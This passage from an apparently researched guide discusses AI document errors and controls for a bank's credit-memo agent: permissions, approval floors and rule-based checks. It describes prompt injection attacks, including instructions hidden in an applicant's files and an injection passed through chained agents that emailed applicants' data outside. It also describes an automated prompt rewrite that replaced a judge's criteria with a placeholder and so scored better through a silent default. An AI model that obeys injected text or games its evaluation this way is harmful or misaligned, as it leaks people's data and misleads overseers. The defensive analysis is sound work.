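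One of the three scribes repeatedly left out diagnoses. In one consultation, the clinician told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis. The note included the resulting advice but not the diagnosis, so a later doctor would see a treatment plan without the reason for it. The largest group of errors in the census concerned allergies and medication, and many of these were also omissions. In one example, the clinician asked about allergies and the patient answered, but the note recorded a new prescription without any allergy information.

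Earlier audits by human reviewers found that omissions made up between 54% and 86% of scribes' errors, while Fox and colleagues found 23.1%. Much of this gap may come from how the errors were counted. The models in the census accepted 6.1% of the proposed omissions, compared with 24.6% of the proposed fabrications. Unlike a fabrication, an omission depends on a judgement about what the note should have contained. In a sample of 40 rejected omissions, a quarter were rejected because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note. The one earlier study that counted by note found omissions in 18% of notes, close to the census figure of 15.4%.

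Omissions are particularly hard to notice in a document that reads well. A credit officer who doubts a figure can look it up, but has nothing to check when the memo leaves out a clause. To find the omission, the officer would have to read the loan agreement with the memo's purpose in mind, which is most of the work the agent was supposed to save. Models used to check drafts also have trouble detecting omissions.

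### How clinicians' own notes compare

Human notes contain many of the same errors. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) audited 98 notes that clinicians had written for the same recorded consultations. Researchers have often used these notes as the correct answer when scoring AI scribes. Every note differed materially from its transcript. The British notes averaged 10.7 material discrepancies each, and the US notes averaged 7.1. The British notes contained 1,030 discrepancies of all grades, of which 56% were missing facts. The researchers graded 345 of the 1,030 as critical.

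The clinicians also recorded uncertain statements as definite ones. In one consultation, "i think you've got a little contusion" became a definite diagnosis in the note. Models that learn from clinical notes may therefore learn to state guesses as facts.

The audit and the census counted different things, so their figures do not show that the scribes were better than the clinicians. The audit found a discrepancy in 100% of the human notes, but it checked whether facts from the transcript appeared in the note, and a good clinician leaves some out on purpose. The census counted only errors that two models had tried and failed to refute, and it found them in 31.3% of the scribes' notes. The lenient review, which found errors in 96.5% of the scribes' notes, is probably the closer comparison.

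A fair comparison would hold AI scribes and clinicians to the same standard, and Fox and colleagues describe two studies that did. Palm and colleagues (2025), who work for a scribe supplier, found hallucinations in 31% of their product's notes and 20% of doctors' notes on the same consultations. Reddy and colleagues (2026) had 30 raters score notes from 11 scribes and 18 people without knowing who or what had written them, and the scribes' notes scored lower on every measure of quality. However, the second study's rating scale is of doubtful reliability. When other researchers had two people rate the same emergency department notes with the original version of the scale, their scores barely correlated. On this evidence, the scribes made more errors than the clinicians, but the clinicians made enough errors that matching them would be a weak safety target.

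### Damage to existing text during editing

Moving a paragraph in a word processor leaves its words unchanged. A language model asked to do the same often regenerates the whole document token by token, including names and figures that should stay the same. This can introduce errors in passages that nobody asked the agent to change.

*LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured this damage with a benchmark, DELEGATE-52, which contains 310 sets of real documents and editing tasks from 52 fields, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Checking a complex edit normally requires an expert to write the correct result first. The researchers avoided this by pairing each instruction with its reverse. In one task, a model splits a charity's accounts into separate files by type of expense. In a new session, it has to merge those files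 back into one in date order. If it makes no mistakes, the result should be equivalent to the original.

The researchers wrote a program for each field to compare the two versions. For a recipe, the program extracts the ingredients, steps and tips, and combines them into a score with weights of 40%, 40% and 20%. Changing 200 grams of butter to 0.2 kilograms doesn't change the score, but changing it to 800 grams lowers the score sharply. Each test ran ten round trips in a row, or 20 edits. The model also received 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related documents that weren't needed for the edits.

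All 19 models damaged the documents. The table gives the average score for the three best models, where 100 means a document equivalent to the original.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 10 edits | After 20 edits | Runs with at least one large failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |

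These three lost an average of 25% by the end, and all 19 models together lost about half. About 80% of the total damage came from large failures, which Laban and colleagues defined as drops of at least ten points in a single round trip. In other rounds the models returned the document almost intact. An officer who checked the first few edits closely and found nothing wrong might therefore trust the agent just before its first serious mistake.

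Weaker models damaged documents mostly by deleting content, while the best models mostly altered it. A deletion may show up as a shorter file or a missing row, but a document with a changed amount still looks complete.

Scores were lower on longer documents. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4 on documents of 1,000 tokens and 59.9 on documents of 10,000. Removing the unneeded documents raised its usual score from 71.5 to 77.8. The researchers also gave four models tools for reading and writing files and running code, which in principle would let a model replace one line and leave the rest alone. All four scored lower with the tools, by an average of six points. The harness was basic, though, and a better one might force the model to make smaller changes.

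The test is harsher than most office work because nobody looked at the documents between edits, and many of the tasks reorganised a whole document, which models found harder than local changes. The models also did much better in some fields, and 17 of the 19 could edit Python code with almost no loss. Models have also improved quickly. GPT 4o scored 14.7 after 20 edits, and GPT 5.4, released 16 months later, scored 71.5. The 25% describes the best models of early 2026, and those released since may well do better. The pattern of rare, large errors is more likely to hold for newer models, and it matters more to the bank because it means that a few clean edits are poor evidence that the next one will be clean.

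### Weak analysis built on correct facts

A document can be accurate throughout and still lead its reader to a bad decision. Law360's *Glut Of AI Filings Bogs Down Courts' Workload* describes a filing in a Washington state court that the judge believed a chatbot had written. The filing cited the law accurately and explained correctly what each authority stood for, but none of it was relevant to the case. *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) includes arguments that quietly hurt the client among AI's legal mistakes.

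One likely cause is that a model has seen many documents of the same type and reproduces the points they usually contain. A typical credit memo discusses revenue, margins, existing debt and security, but an unusual application may depend on a connection between two facts that is irrelevant to most applications.

Suppose the furniture maker's forecast shows £560,000 a year available for loan payments, and payments on the new loan would average £480,000 a year. The memo correctly states that the firm can cover its payments 1.17 times. Two pages earlier, it correctly reports that one customer, whose contract ends next year, accounts for half of sales. The forecast assumes that the contract will continue. If it doesn't, the firm probably can't repay the loan, but the memo recommends approval without noting that the 1.17 figure depends on the contract.

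The memo leaves out a step of reasoning. An officer could check every number against the source files and find no mistake, and the memo includes both the customer's share of sales and the date of the contract. An experienced lender would probably supply the missing step at once, but a colleague hired to check figures might not.

Weak analysis is also the hardest of the seven errors to count. An auditor can look up a citation or compare a clinical note with a transcript, but someone has to analyse the application again to judge the credit memo, and experienced officers may disagree about the result. A drop in fabricated citations is therefore weak evidence that the arguments they support have improved.

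### How content errors differ from software errors

Conventional programs catch many of their own failures. A payroll program that receives a name where it expects a salary will usually stop. Such checks miss some failures, including Horizon's false shortfalls, but they routinely miss content errors, because a false sentence is as well formed as a true one. A check that the allergy field was filled in would have accepted the note with the invented aspirin allergy and rejected one with the field left blank, although the blank would have been safer.

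Software faults also have a specific location in the code, such as the misnamed parameter that caused Horizon's pouch fault, but no equivalent line of code lies behind the invented aspirin allergy. Of the 141 notes written by the scribe that produced it, 84 had no verified failure, so its developers would have to run many more consultations to tell whether a change had worked.

Finally, a deterministic program fails the same way whenever the same conditions recur, so engineers can search old records for traces of the failure. An agent's individual mistakes vary, but the same kinds of mistake recur. In the DELEGATE-52 tests, models made new mistakes when they repeated the same editing task. In the scribe census, two or more products sometimes made the same kind of error on the same consultation, such as recording an examination that never happened. The bank can therefore expect some assumptions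 stated as facts and some missing clauses in its next hundred memos, but it can't predict which memos will contain them. A second agent from another supplier may also go wrong on the same application as the first.

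## Limiting what the agent can read, change and send

The bank may not know which memos will contain an error, but it can limit the harm in advance by restricting what the agent can do. A wrong due date does little harm while the memo is in a draft folder. If the agent can also file the memo as approved, the same mistake can cost the bank £2 million. If the agent can send email, it may send the applicant's accounts to a stranger.

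Least privilege is the rule that a program or person gets only the access its task requires. Engineers also follow it for conventional software, but they can read that software's code to find out which files it will open. An agent's next step depends on text the model has yet to generate, so nobody can list its actions beforehand, and its permissions are the only firm limit on them.

### Permissions for the credit-memo agent

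For the furniture maker's memo, the bank could set these permissions:

| Action | Permission | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read files | The 12 source files and the bank's lending policy | With access to every customer's files, the agent could put another firm's figures in the memo. |
| Search the web | No, apart from the public company register | Anyone can publish a web page, and a search can reveal the application to outsiders. |
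| Write | New drafts in one folder for this application | Nobody outside the credit team relies on anything in that folder. |
| Overwrite or delete | No | The officer needs the source files and earlier drafts to check the memo. |
| Send | No | Nobody can reliably recall an email once it has left the bank. |
| File in the loan record | No | Other staff treat whatever is in the record as approved. |
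| Sign | No | A signature commits a named person to answer for the memo, which software cannot do. |

The ban on overwriting also limits the kind of editing damage seen in the DELEGATE-52 tests, because it preserves the earlier draft, which an officer needs to restore an altered passage.

Web access needs care because it lets the agent send information as well as read it. To run a search or open a page, the harness sends text to an outside server, so a search for the furniture maker's name and debts reveals something about the loan to the search company. If a bank bans email but allows unrestricted web searches, the agent can still send information out.

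The bank can enforce most of the table by not giving the agent certain tools. If the harness has no function for sending email, a model that tries to call one gets an error message. Lander & Rogers' *Human in the loop by design*, a law firm's guide for companies that use agents, recommends giving an agent a tool that drafts emails but not one that sends them. Even a well-written instruction not to send email can't replace this restriction, because the model may not follow it.

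The harness also needs credentials, such as a password or digital key, to open the bank's files. If it uses the credit officer's login, the agent can open everything the officer can, and the bank's logs will record the agent's access as the officer's. *The Integrator Advantage* (2026), a paper on agents in small and medium-sized companies, recommends a separate identity for the agent and short-lived credentials. The bank could issue a key that opens only this application's files and expires after two hours, so a thief who found it in a log the next day couldn't use it.

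### From reading to acting alone

Lander & Rogers sorts permissions into four tiers. In the first, an agent may only read, summarise and draft. In the second, it may also propose actions but not carry them out. In the third, it may act once a person has explicitly approved, and in the fourth, it may act alone. The firm reserves the fourth tier for low-risk, reversible internal tasks, and wants continuous monitoring even then. It would always leave external messages, final decisions and irreversible actions to a person.

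The bank can choose a tier for each action instead of one for the whole agent. The credit-memo agent reads the 12 files and proposes a recommendation. If a bank statement is missing, the agent could draft a request to the applicant, and the harness could send it after the officer approves the text. The agent can save another draft without approval because doing so is fairly harmless.

The most important step is turning a draft into something others rely on. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) advises teams to identify the decision that gives proposed work an outside effect, such as publishing it, changing data or contacting a customer, and to name the person who owns that decision. For the memo, this is the decision to move it from the draft folder to the official loan record, which the credit officer owns.

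Storing drafts separately from loan records makes the officer's decision hard to bypass. The agent can open the draft folder but not the loan record, and a different program copies the memo into the record after the officer signs. That program should copy only the version the officer read, because otherwise a late revision by the agent could enter the record under the officer's name. It can check this by comparing the digital fingerprint of the file it is about to copy with that of the version the officer read. A digital fingerprint is a short code computed from a file's contents that changes when the contents do.

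### Why code must decide when approval is needed

An approval step protects the bank only if something reliably triggers it. The easiest trigger would be letting the model ask for approval whenever it judges a case risky. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, tested how two models made that choice when setting up accounts for new employees.

The researchers used 166 synthetic employee profiles from a company that runs contact centres. For each profile, the model chose one of three routes: standard, enhanced or human approval. The company's policy required human approval for anyone with high data access who was also a manager or a contractor. This rule applied to 43 profiles. The prompt listed the three routes and the employee's details but left out the policy.

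Qwen2.5 put all 43 sensitive profiles on the enhanced route and mentioned their higher risk in its written reasons, but it sent none of them for human approval. Its overall accuracy on the approval question was still 74.1%, because the other 123 profiles didn't need approval. A manager who saw only that figure would not have known that the model had missed every case that did. The second model, llama3.1, erred in the other direction by also sending ten ordinary profiles for approval.

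Pacella and colleagues then added a floor, a minimum that ordinary code works out from the policy and the employee's record. With the routes ranked from standard up to human approval, the harness applies

$$\text{final route} = \max(\text{model's proposal},\ \text{policy minimum})$$

If the model's output is invalid, for example because it names a route that doesn't exist, the code ignores it and follows the policy alone.

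| Configuration | Sensitive profiles sent for approval (of 43) | Other profiles sent for approval (of 123) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 alone | 0 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5 with floor | 43 | 0 |
| llama3.1 alone | 43 | 10 |
| llama3.1 with floor | 43 | 8 |

The floor did not make Qwen2.5 better at choosing routes. In the log, the model still proposes the enhanced route for the sensitive profiles, and the code then raises it. A floor never lowers a route, so llama3.1 still sent people unnecessary work. The small drop from ten to eight must come from variation between runs.

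The perfect score with the floor was guaranteed, as the researchers acknowledge, because the same policy set both the floor and the right answers. The models' results without the floor are more informative, though the test put them at a disadvantage because both are small and neither was given the policy. A current large model with the policy in its prompt would probably do much better, but the bank would have to measure how much better, and measure again whenever the model or prompt changed. The floor needs no extra model calls and gives the same answer every time.

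The floor depends on the accuracy of the data it reads. Pacella and colleagues assumed that the employee records were correct and did not test cases where a model first had to extract the facts from a document. Suppose the bank requires a second officer's approval for every loan above £1 million. The code should take the amount from the application system rather than the agent's memo, where a misplaced decimal point could turn £2 million into £200,000 and remove the requirement for a second approval.

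Some rules should stop the agent and others should only warn. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (2026) calls these hard and soft rules. Its hard rules require approval for email to recipients outside a trusted list and escalate payments above a threshold, while a soft rule flags trades in risky shares for review. When a rule requires approval, the harness has to pause the run. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes code that registers the pending decision, notifies the approver and resumes the run only after an answer arrives, so the action waits if the approver is away.

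Developers of trading agents often rely on the model to limit its own trades. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) examined 15 academic designs, seven of which had released their code. None of the seven enforced a cap on position size or a stop-loss (a rule that limits losses by selling at a set price) outside the model. These releases could not place real orders, so nobody had lost money as a result. To estimate the potential losses, Wang and Saxena simulated a market with 400 agents that imitated how three current models trade. One fake headline crashed the market in every run. Automatic halts and hard loss limits in ordinary code prevented the crashes, although the models were still as easy to fool.

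### Why a model cannot keep instructions and data apart

Permissions also protect the bank from people who deliberately try to steer the model. Prompt injection happens when the model treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre gives the example of a job applicant who hides text in a CV telling the recruiter's system to approve it. The furniture maker supplied many of the 12 files, so it could hide a similar instruction in its cash-flow forecast.

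Databases once had a problem that looks much the same. Suppose a program asks for a customer's name and pastes the answer into a command written in SQL, the usual language for database queries. An attacker can type a command where the name should go, and the database may carry it out. Programmers prevent this with parameterised queries, in which the program sends the command with a blank in it and supplies the name separately. The database then treats whatever the attacker types as a name to look up, never as part of the command.

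A language model has no equivalent of the blank. The bank's instructions, the officer's request and the text of the forecast all reach it as one sequence of tokens, and any of them can affect the scores for the next token. A developer can put markers around the forecast and tell the model to treat the text between them as data, but the markers and the warning are only more tokens in the same sequence. Training can make the model less likely to follow instructions in a file, but it doesn't make this impossible.

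David C thinks prompt injection may never be prevented as fully as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. Filters that look for known phrases do not solve the problem, because attackers can keep rewording their instructions. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) cites research in which attackers got past twelve recent defences by adapting to each one.

David C argues that it is better to assume outsiders can confuse the model and to limit what it can do when they succeed. As a rule of thumb, a model processing text from some party should have no more privileges than that party. The bank would let the furniture maker put its case to a credit officer, but wouldn't let the firm edit the loan record or read another customer's accounts. An agent that has read the firm's forecast should face the same restrictions.

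The harness can apply this rule by withdrawing tools partway through a run. Dongol used Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show when this works. An injected instruction can't disclose anything that the planned task wouldn't have disclosed anyway if, by the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the harness has permanently withdrawn every tool the instruction could use. The proof covers agents that follow a plan written beforehand, and instructions that each trigger a single tool call. If the harness withdraws the tools later, the model could act on an instruction between reading it and losing the tools.

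An agent that answers emails could not do its job under this rule, since it must read an email before replying. The rule limits the credit-memo agent very little, because the harness can fetch the company register entry and then withdraw web access before opening the applicant's files.

Agents that must act after reading can instead ask a person for approval, but the person has to approve the exact content. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the approval permits the agent's next email whatever it contains. An injected instruction makes the agent send private data first, which uses up the approval, so the harness blocks the reply the user approved. If the approval covers only the exact text, the harness blocks the private data instead. A small leak remains, because someone who can time the messages may learn whether the private data matched the approved reply.

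### How CaMeL separates planning from reading

Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich proposed CaMeL in 2025 for agents that must read outside text and then act. It restores part of the missing boundary by combining two language models with an ordinary program that runs the plan. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains how the parts fit together.

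Suppose the bank has a separate email assistant, and an officer asks it to send the head of lending the due date of the furniture maker's older loan. The planning model receives this request and a list of tools, but none of the files. It writes a short program such as this one:

```
agreement = read_file("older loan agreement")
due_date = ask_reader("When does this loan fall due?", agreement)
send_email(to="head of lending", text=due_date)
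```

Ordinary software then runs the program line by line. It opens the agreement and stores the text under the name "agreement". The planning model can use that name in its program without seeing the text, so nothing in the agreement can add a step to the plan.

For the second line, the software passes the agreement to another language model, the reader, which has no tools. If the agreement contains an injected instruction to send the firm's accounts to an outsider, the reader may well try to follow it, but it can only return text. The software stores that text as the due date and goes on to the third line.

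The software also records where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this record against the bank's rules before every tool call. A rule might require the recipient's address to come from the officer's request, never from a file. Girrens and Wang (2026), in *SPA*, show that an agent that follows its plan perfectly will still pay an attacker whose account number is on an invoice, even though the invoice contains no instruction. Their design treats a result as no more trustworthy than its least trusted source, so a summary of an untrusted email stays untrusted.

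The separation can fail when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants. The first agent fetched the applicants' details from a database that contained an injected instruction. A coordinating agent had the details summarised and put the summary into its request to the third agent, whose job was to send messages. The third agent's planning model treated the whole request as trusted, and the agent emailed the applicants' data to an outside address. The researchers fixed this by passing instructions and untrusted data between agents through separate channels. A bank whose drafting agent passes text to other agents would need something similar.

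### What the protection costs in useful work

Researchers usually test these designs on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, messaging, travel and banking tasks with instructions injected into some of the material. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, ran it with GPT-4o and no special defence. The agent completed 83.0% of the tasks when nobody attacked it, and 57.7% of attacks succeeded. They quote CaMeL's published results as 53.6% of tasks completed and no successful attacks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a separate run of CaMeL's released code, adapted to a different test set-up. All 629 attacks failed, but the agent completed only 29 of the 97 tasks.

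The checks on where values came from seem to account for much of the drop in completed tasks. When Girrens and Wang switched these checks off, leaving SPA protected only by the separation of planning from reading, the agent completed 53.0% of tasks and four of 949 attacks succeeded. With the checks on, it completed only 29.0% of tasks, and no attacks succeeded. The checks rejected about half of all plans, often because a legitimate task needed outside information for an action. For example, a user who asks an agent to pay an invoice usually wants it to use the account number on the invoice.

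Results from Peters-Gill and colleagues also suggest that most of the protection comes from separation. In their tests with several agents, using CaMeL on each agent reduced successful attacks from 12.9% to 0.2%, even though they set no rules about where values could go. Separate channels between the agents reduced the rate to zero. The loss of useful work tended to be smaller with more capable models and was modest with the strongest.

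AgentDojo makes designs that plan everything in advance look better than they are, because only six of its 97 tasks require a change of plan. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) has 60 tasks that all require one, spread across shopping, software projects and daily life. Each task also depends on a helpful instruction in outside material, such as a notice on a checkout page to log in first, so an agent that ignores all such instructions can't finish. The table shows some of the results for GPT-4o.

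| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Spotlighting, which marks outside text as untrusted | 55.0% | 27.6% |
| DRIFT, which plans first but can allow changes | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% |

CaMeL also completed no tasks with the three other models in the main comparison. This is not very surprising, because every task was one that a fixed program could not handle. Li and colleagues told the agents to finish without asking the user for confirmation, so the agents could not change course by getting approval. The researchers mainly tested somewhat older models because newer ones have probably been trained on the standard attacks, and they describe their attacks as weak against the latest models. The results are therefore better evidence of how much work each defence prevents than of how often an attack would succeed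 today.

Drafting a credit memo is closer to AgentDyn's tasks than to AgentDojo's. The agent knows to look for the first lender's letter of consent only after it finds the clause that requires one. *Twin Agent* (2026) argues more generally that a plan written before the agent reads anything can't use what the agent learns as it works, so it suits long tasks badly. The bank could ask for a program that lists every condition in every loan agreement and searches all the files for each one, but somebody would have to foresee the need for that search.

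The memo agent does not need CaMeL because it never has to send or file anything. The bank can let it read the 12 files in any order, change its plan freely and save the result in the draft folder. CaMeL makes more sense for the bank's email assistant, whose tasks are short and predictable and whose mistakes can reach people outside the bank.

### False statements in a permitted place

Neither approach protects the text the agent writes. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) discusses an assistant that emails today's schedule to the user's boss. With a plan like CaMeL's, an injected instruction in the calendar can't change the recipient, but it can change the text of the email. In the same way, the bank's email assistant could give the wrong due date in an email to the correct recipient.

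*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) suggests a stricter policy for such cases, which also requires the contents of a message to come from trusted sources. This could work for a payment, where the account number can come from the bank's own records. But the policy would block almost the whole credit memo, because most of the memo's contents come from files the applicant supplied.

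Most false statements don't involve an attacker. When the memo wrongly gives the due date as 2031, every permission check passes, because the agent has read only the files it was allowed to read and has written only in its own folder. A record of where the date came from would show that the source was the forecast, not the signed agreement. Ordinary code could then reject the date, but that rule would restrict content, not access. Permissions also can't make the agent mention the first lender's consent, because leaving something out requires no access.

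## Checks on sources and drafts by ordinary code

If the agent writes 2031 in the memo, which permissions can't prevent, a short program can compare that date with the signed loan agreement. Such a program is a rule-based check, ordinary code that passes or blocks an action or draft the same way every time. The harness can run some of these checks on the source files before drafting and others on the finished memo. They take almost no time or computing power to repeat, and a developer can find out exactly why one failed, but they work only where someone has managed to write a rule.

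### Checking the files before drafting

If an agent receives the wrong files, it can write a careful memo based on the wrong facts. The harness can test the furniture maker's 12 files before passing any of them to the model.

| Requirement | Test in code | What the test can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Every file is present | All 12 files open without an error and contain text. | A page missing from a scanned agreement |
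| The files are current | The management accounts end within the last three months. | A newer version that nobody uploaded |
| They concern the right company | The company registration number in each file matches the application. | Another firm's figures pasted into the right form |
| They agree with each other | Every file that gives the older loan's due date gives the same one. | An error that all the files share |

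The last test would find 2028 in the loan agreement and 2031 in the forecast. Code can't determine which is right from the dates alone, but the bank can add a rule that a signed agreement outranks a forecast. Without such a rule, the harness should send the conflict to the credit officer.

When a test fails, the harness should stop or record the gap, and never fill it with a default value. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated software from 1 to 5, and a second repeatedly rewrote the first model's instructions to bring its ratings closer to those of human experts. One rewrite replaced all the scoring criteria with a placeholder. The first model then returned text without any ratings, and the harness recorded a 3 for everything without reporting the failure. Because 3 was closer to the human average than the original ratings were,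 the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, and the system adopted the broken instructions.

### One sentence of the memo

Suppose the memo states: "Revenue fell 12% to £4.10 million." The audited accounts give revenue of £4.66 million for the previous year and £4.10 million for the latest one. If the harness has already copied the accounts into a table with labelled rows and years, code can check that £4.10 million is the latest year's revenue, that "fell" matches the direction of the change, and that the percentage is right:

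$$\frac{4.66 - 4.10}{4.66} \approx 0.120$$

This check would catch the common mistake of dividing by the later figure, which gives 14%. It would also show that, because the two revenue figures are rounded, the true fall could be anywhere from 11.8% to 12.2%. The sources therefore support the memo's 12%, but not the more precise 12.0%.

To run the check, the code needs a record of which two years the sentence compares. The model could provide this by attaching a reference to each figure as it writes. *AI-Assisted Authoring for Transparent, Data-Driven Documents* (2026) describes a similar prototype, which links phrases in a text to queries on the underlying data, and lists ambiguity among the common causes of failure. For example, "fell" could mean a fall since last year or a fall below the forecast.

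None of these checks can show whether the fall matters to the loan. The sentence is true whether the firm has dropped an unprofitable range of chairs or is losing its largest customer.

### Matching a number to its meaning

A cruder check would search the files for "4.10" and pass the sentence if the number appeared. That catches most invented figures but misses real figures used in the wrong place. If the memo gave last year's profit as £560,000, the check would pass it because the cash-flow forecast lists £560,000 as the cash available for loan payments.

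In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) studied research papers written by AI agents, along with the agents' own result files, and labelled 256 numbers by hand. Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 did appear in the files, but for a different experiment, measure or run. One paper reported a multiplier of 1.57, but the only 1.57 in its files was a running time in seconds. A check that only searched the files for each value passed 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers.

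The researchers wrote a stricter checker. It first finds every value in the files that rounds to the number in the paper, then compares the words around the number with the words that label each value. If $C$ is the set of words around the number and $E$ is the set of words in the label, the score is

$$s = \frac{|C \cap E|}{\sqrt{|C \cup E|}\,\sqrt{|C|}}$$

The numerator counts the words the two sets share. The denominator lowers the score of long labels, which would overlap with almost anything. In the memo's sentence, the words around £4.10 million might be "revenue" and "fell", and the label might be "audited accounts revenue". The sets share one word and together contain four different words, so the score is $1/(\sqrt{4}\sqrt{2})$, or about 0.35, which is above the checker's threshold of 0.12. The false profit figure would score zero, because "profit" does not appear in the label "cash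 available for loan payments".

The checker then repeats the search with up to ten nearby decoys, such as 4.08 and 4.12, and certifies the original number only if it scores higher than every decoy. The decoys matter in large files, where a wrong number can match some plausible label by chance. With the decoy test, the checker certified 1.3% of deliberately wrong values, down from 18.9% without it.

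Of the 85 numbers the checker certified, 78 had proper support. But it certified only about 23% of all the numbers, after weighting to represent the papers as a whole. A language model given the same evidence passed far more of the supported numbers, but it also passed 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, while the checker passed seven. Company accounts have more regular labels than research logs, so a checker could probably certify a larger share of a bank's figures.

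### Citations

A citation check usually has two stages. *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations* (2026) first looks up each reference in a public index, then compares its authors, year and place of publication with the indexed record. *MagTrace* (2026) also searches for the title separately from the DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication, so that a mistyped DOI on a real paper doesn't count as a fabrication.

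*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measures how much each stage adds. Its test set mixes genuine references with 14 types of bad ones, including real papers with altered authors or titles.

| Check | Bad references caught | Good references wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Look up the DOI only | 21.8% | 4.3% |
| Compare several fields by rule | 82.0% | 5.1% |
| Apply the rules, then ask a model about uncertain cases | 99.0% | 3.7% |

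The researchers developed the rules alongside the test, so they treat the last two rows as upper limits. The DOI lookup does badly because a false reference can carry a real DOI.

Even a 5% false-alarm rate is a burden when most references are genuine. If 20 of 1,000 references are bad, the rules catch about 16 and flag about 50 good ones. A model that could search the databases freely did much worse, flagging 47.8% of the good references, because it tended to treat one missing record as proof of fabrication. No database is complete, so Kim and colleagues recommend having a person check a reference if only one database lacks it. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (Badalova and Mayr, 2026) reviews five existing tools and also reports problems with extracting references from documents and with incomplete records.

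Code that checks whether each cited work exists should have caught the nonexistent works in Deloitte Australia's report, but it can't detect when a document misdescribes a real source, as happened in the *Munir* case.

### Quotations

The simplest quotation check tests whether the quoted words appear in the source as one unbroken string. It produces many false alarms because a model may straighten a curly apostrophe or shorten a passage with an ellipsis. *VetScore* (2026) tested veterinary answers and found that 80% of GPT-5.4's quotations matched exactly, and 93% did once the check allowed for ellipses. Most of the quotations that failed across all the models were faithful paraphrases or differed from the source only in formatting.

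A looser check scores similarity. *OpenNovelty* (2026), which describes a system for judging whether research papers are new, aligns the words of the quotation with those of the source and uses the ratio

$$\frac{2M}{T}$$

where $M$ is the number of matching words and $T$ is the total number of words in the two passages. The system accepts a quotation if its confidence score is above 0.6, and it withdraws any finding against a paper's novelty that has no verified quotation.

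Similarity is a dangerous measure for legal text. Suppose the loan agreement states, "The borrower may not take on new debt without the first lender's consent." If the memo quotes the clause without "not", 24 of the 25 words in the two versions still match, a ratio of 0.96. The bank would do better to ignore differences in spacing, capitals and punctuation, allow marked ellipses, and require every remaining word to match. An ellipsis can still leave out a "not", so an officer should see the full clause beside any shortened quotation.

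An exact quotation can fail to support the claim it accompanies. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models 222 clinical questions and required a word-for-word quotation from medical guidelines for every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied genuine quotations for 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. One claim recommended low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy, but its quotation recommended aspirin without mentioning when to start. Much of the missing support was elsewhere in the guideline sections the model had read, and adding it raised the figure to 85.1%. Code could verify the quotations, but the researchers needed a language model to judge whether the quotations supported the claims.

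### Status claims and symbolic guardrails

The memo may state that the bank's valuer has approved the factory's valuation. Code can look for an approval record with the valuer's name, the date and the digital fingerprint of the valuation report, and block the word "approved" if no such record exists. It is safer to have code write the sentence from the record, so that the model cannot get it wrong.

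Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, call this a response template, one of six kinds of symbolic guardrail. Symbolic guardrails are rules in program code that can prevent a forbidden action altogether. Another kind checks a tool call before it runs. For example, an airline's agent should be able to cancel a ticket only if the ticket belongs to the passenger asking.

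The researchers counted how many requirements code could enforce in the policies of three simulated agents: an airline's customer service agent, a voice assistant in a car and an assistant for medical records. Code could enforce 93 of the 126 relevant requirements (74%), and 88 of those 93 needed only simple checks. The researchers then ran the agents with and without the guardrails, keeping the full policy in the prompt in both cases.

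| Agent and model | Tasks with a violation, no guardrails | Tasks completed, no guardrails | Tasks completed, with guardrails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline, GPT-4o | 52% | 36% | 48% |
| Airline, GPT-5 | 20% | 68% | 70% |
| Car, GPT-5 | 21% | 59% | 72% |
| Medical records, GPT-5 | 23% | 59% | 67% |

The guardrails were certain to reduce violations to zero, because the researchers counted only violations of rules that the guardrails enforced. It is more interesting that no completion rate fell, since many developers expect restrictions to hinder agents. The airline agent's gains could be due to chance, however. Hong and colleagues suggest that blocking an action helps because the agent receives an error message explaining the problem and can then try something else.

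The 74% probably overstates what code can do for a credit memo. Code could not enforce requirements about tone, the order of steps in a conversation, common sense or unsupported information, and a bank would most want to enforce the last of these. The share of requirements that code could enforce was also lowest for medical records, at 34 of 57, and a language model had written the medical-records policy because the original test had none.

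### Valid JSON without the required content

Microsoft's *Separating Deterministic Extraction from AI Inference in Industrial Summarization* (2026) describes a system that turned industrial shift logs into summaries for the incoming crew and compliance staff. The first version gave a model the whole log and asked for a summary in JSON, a standard text format with labelled fields. Every output was valid JSON, but none met the data contract, which listed the sections and fields each summary had to contain. Some sections lacked fields and others were empty, so a crew could have read the summary without learning about an unfinished task.

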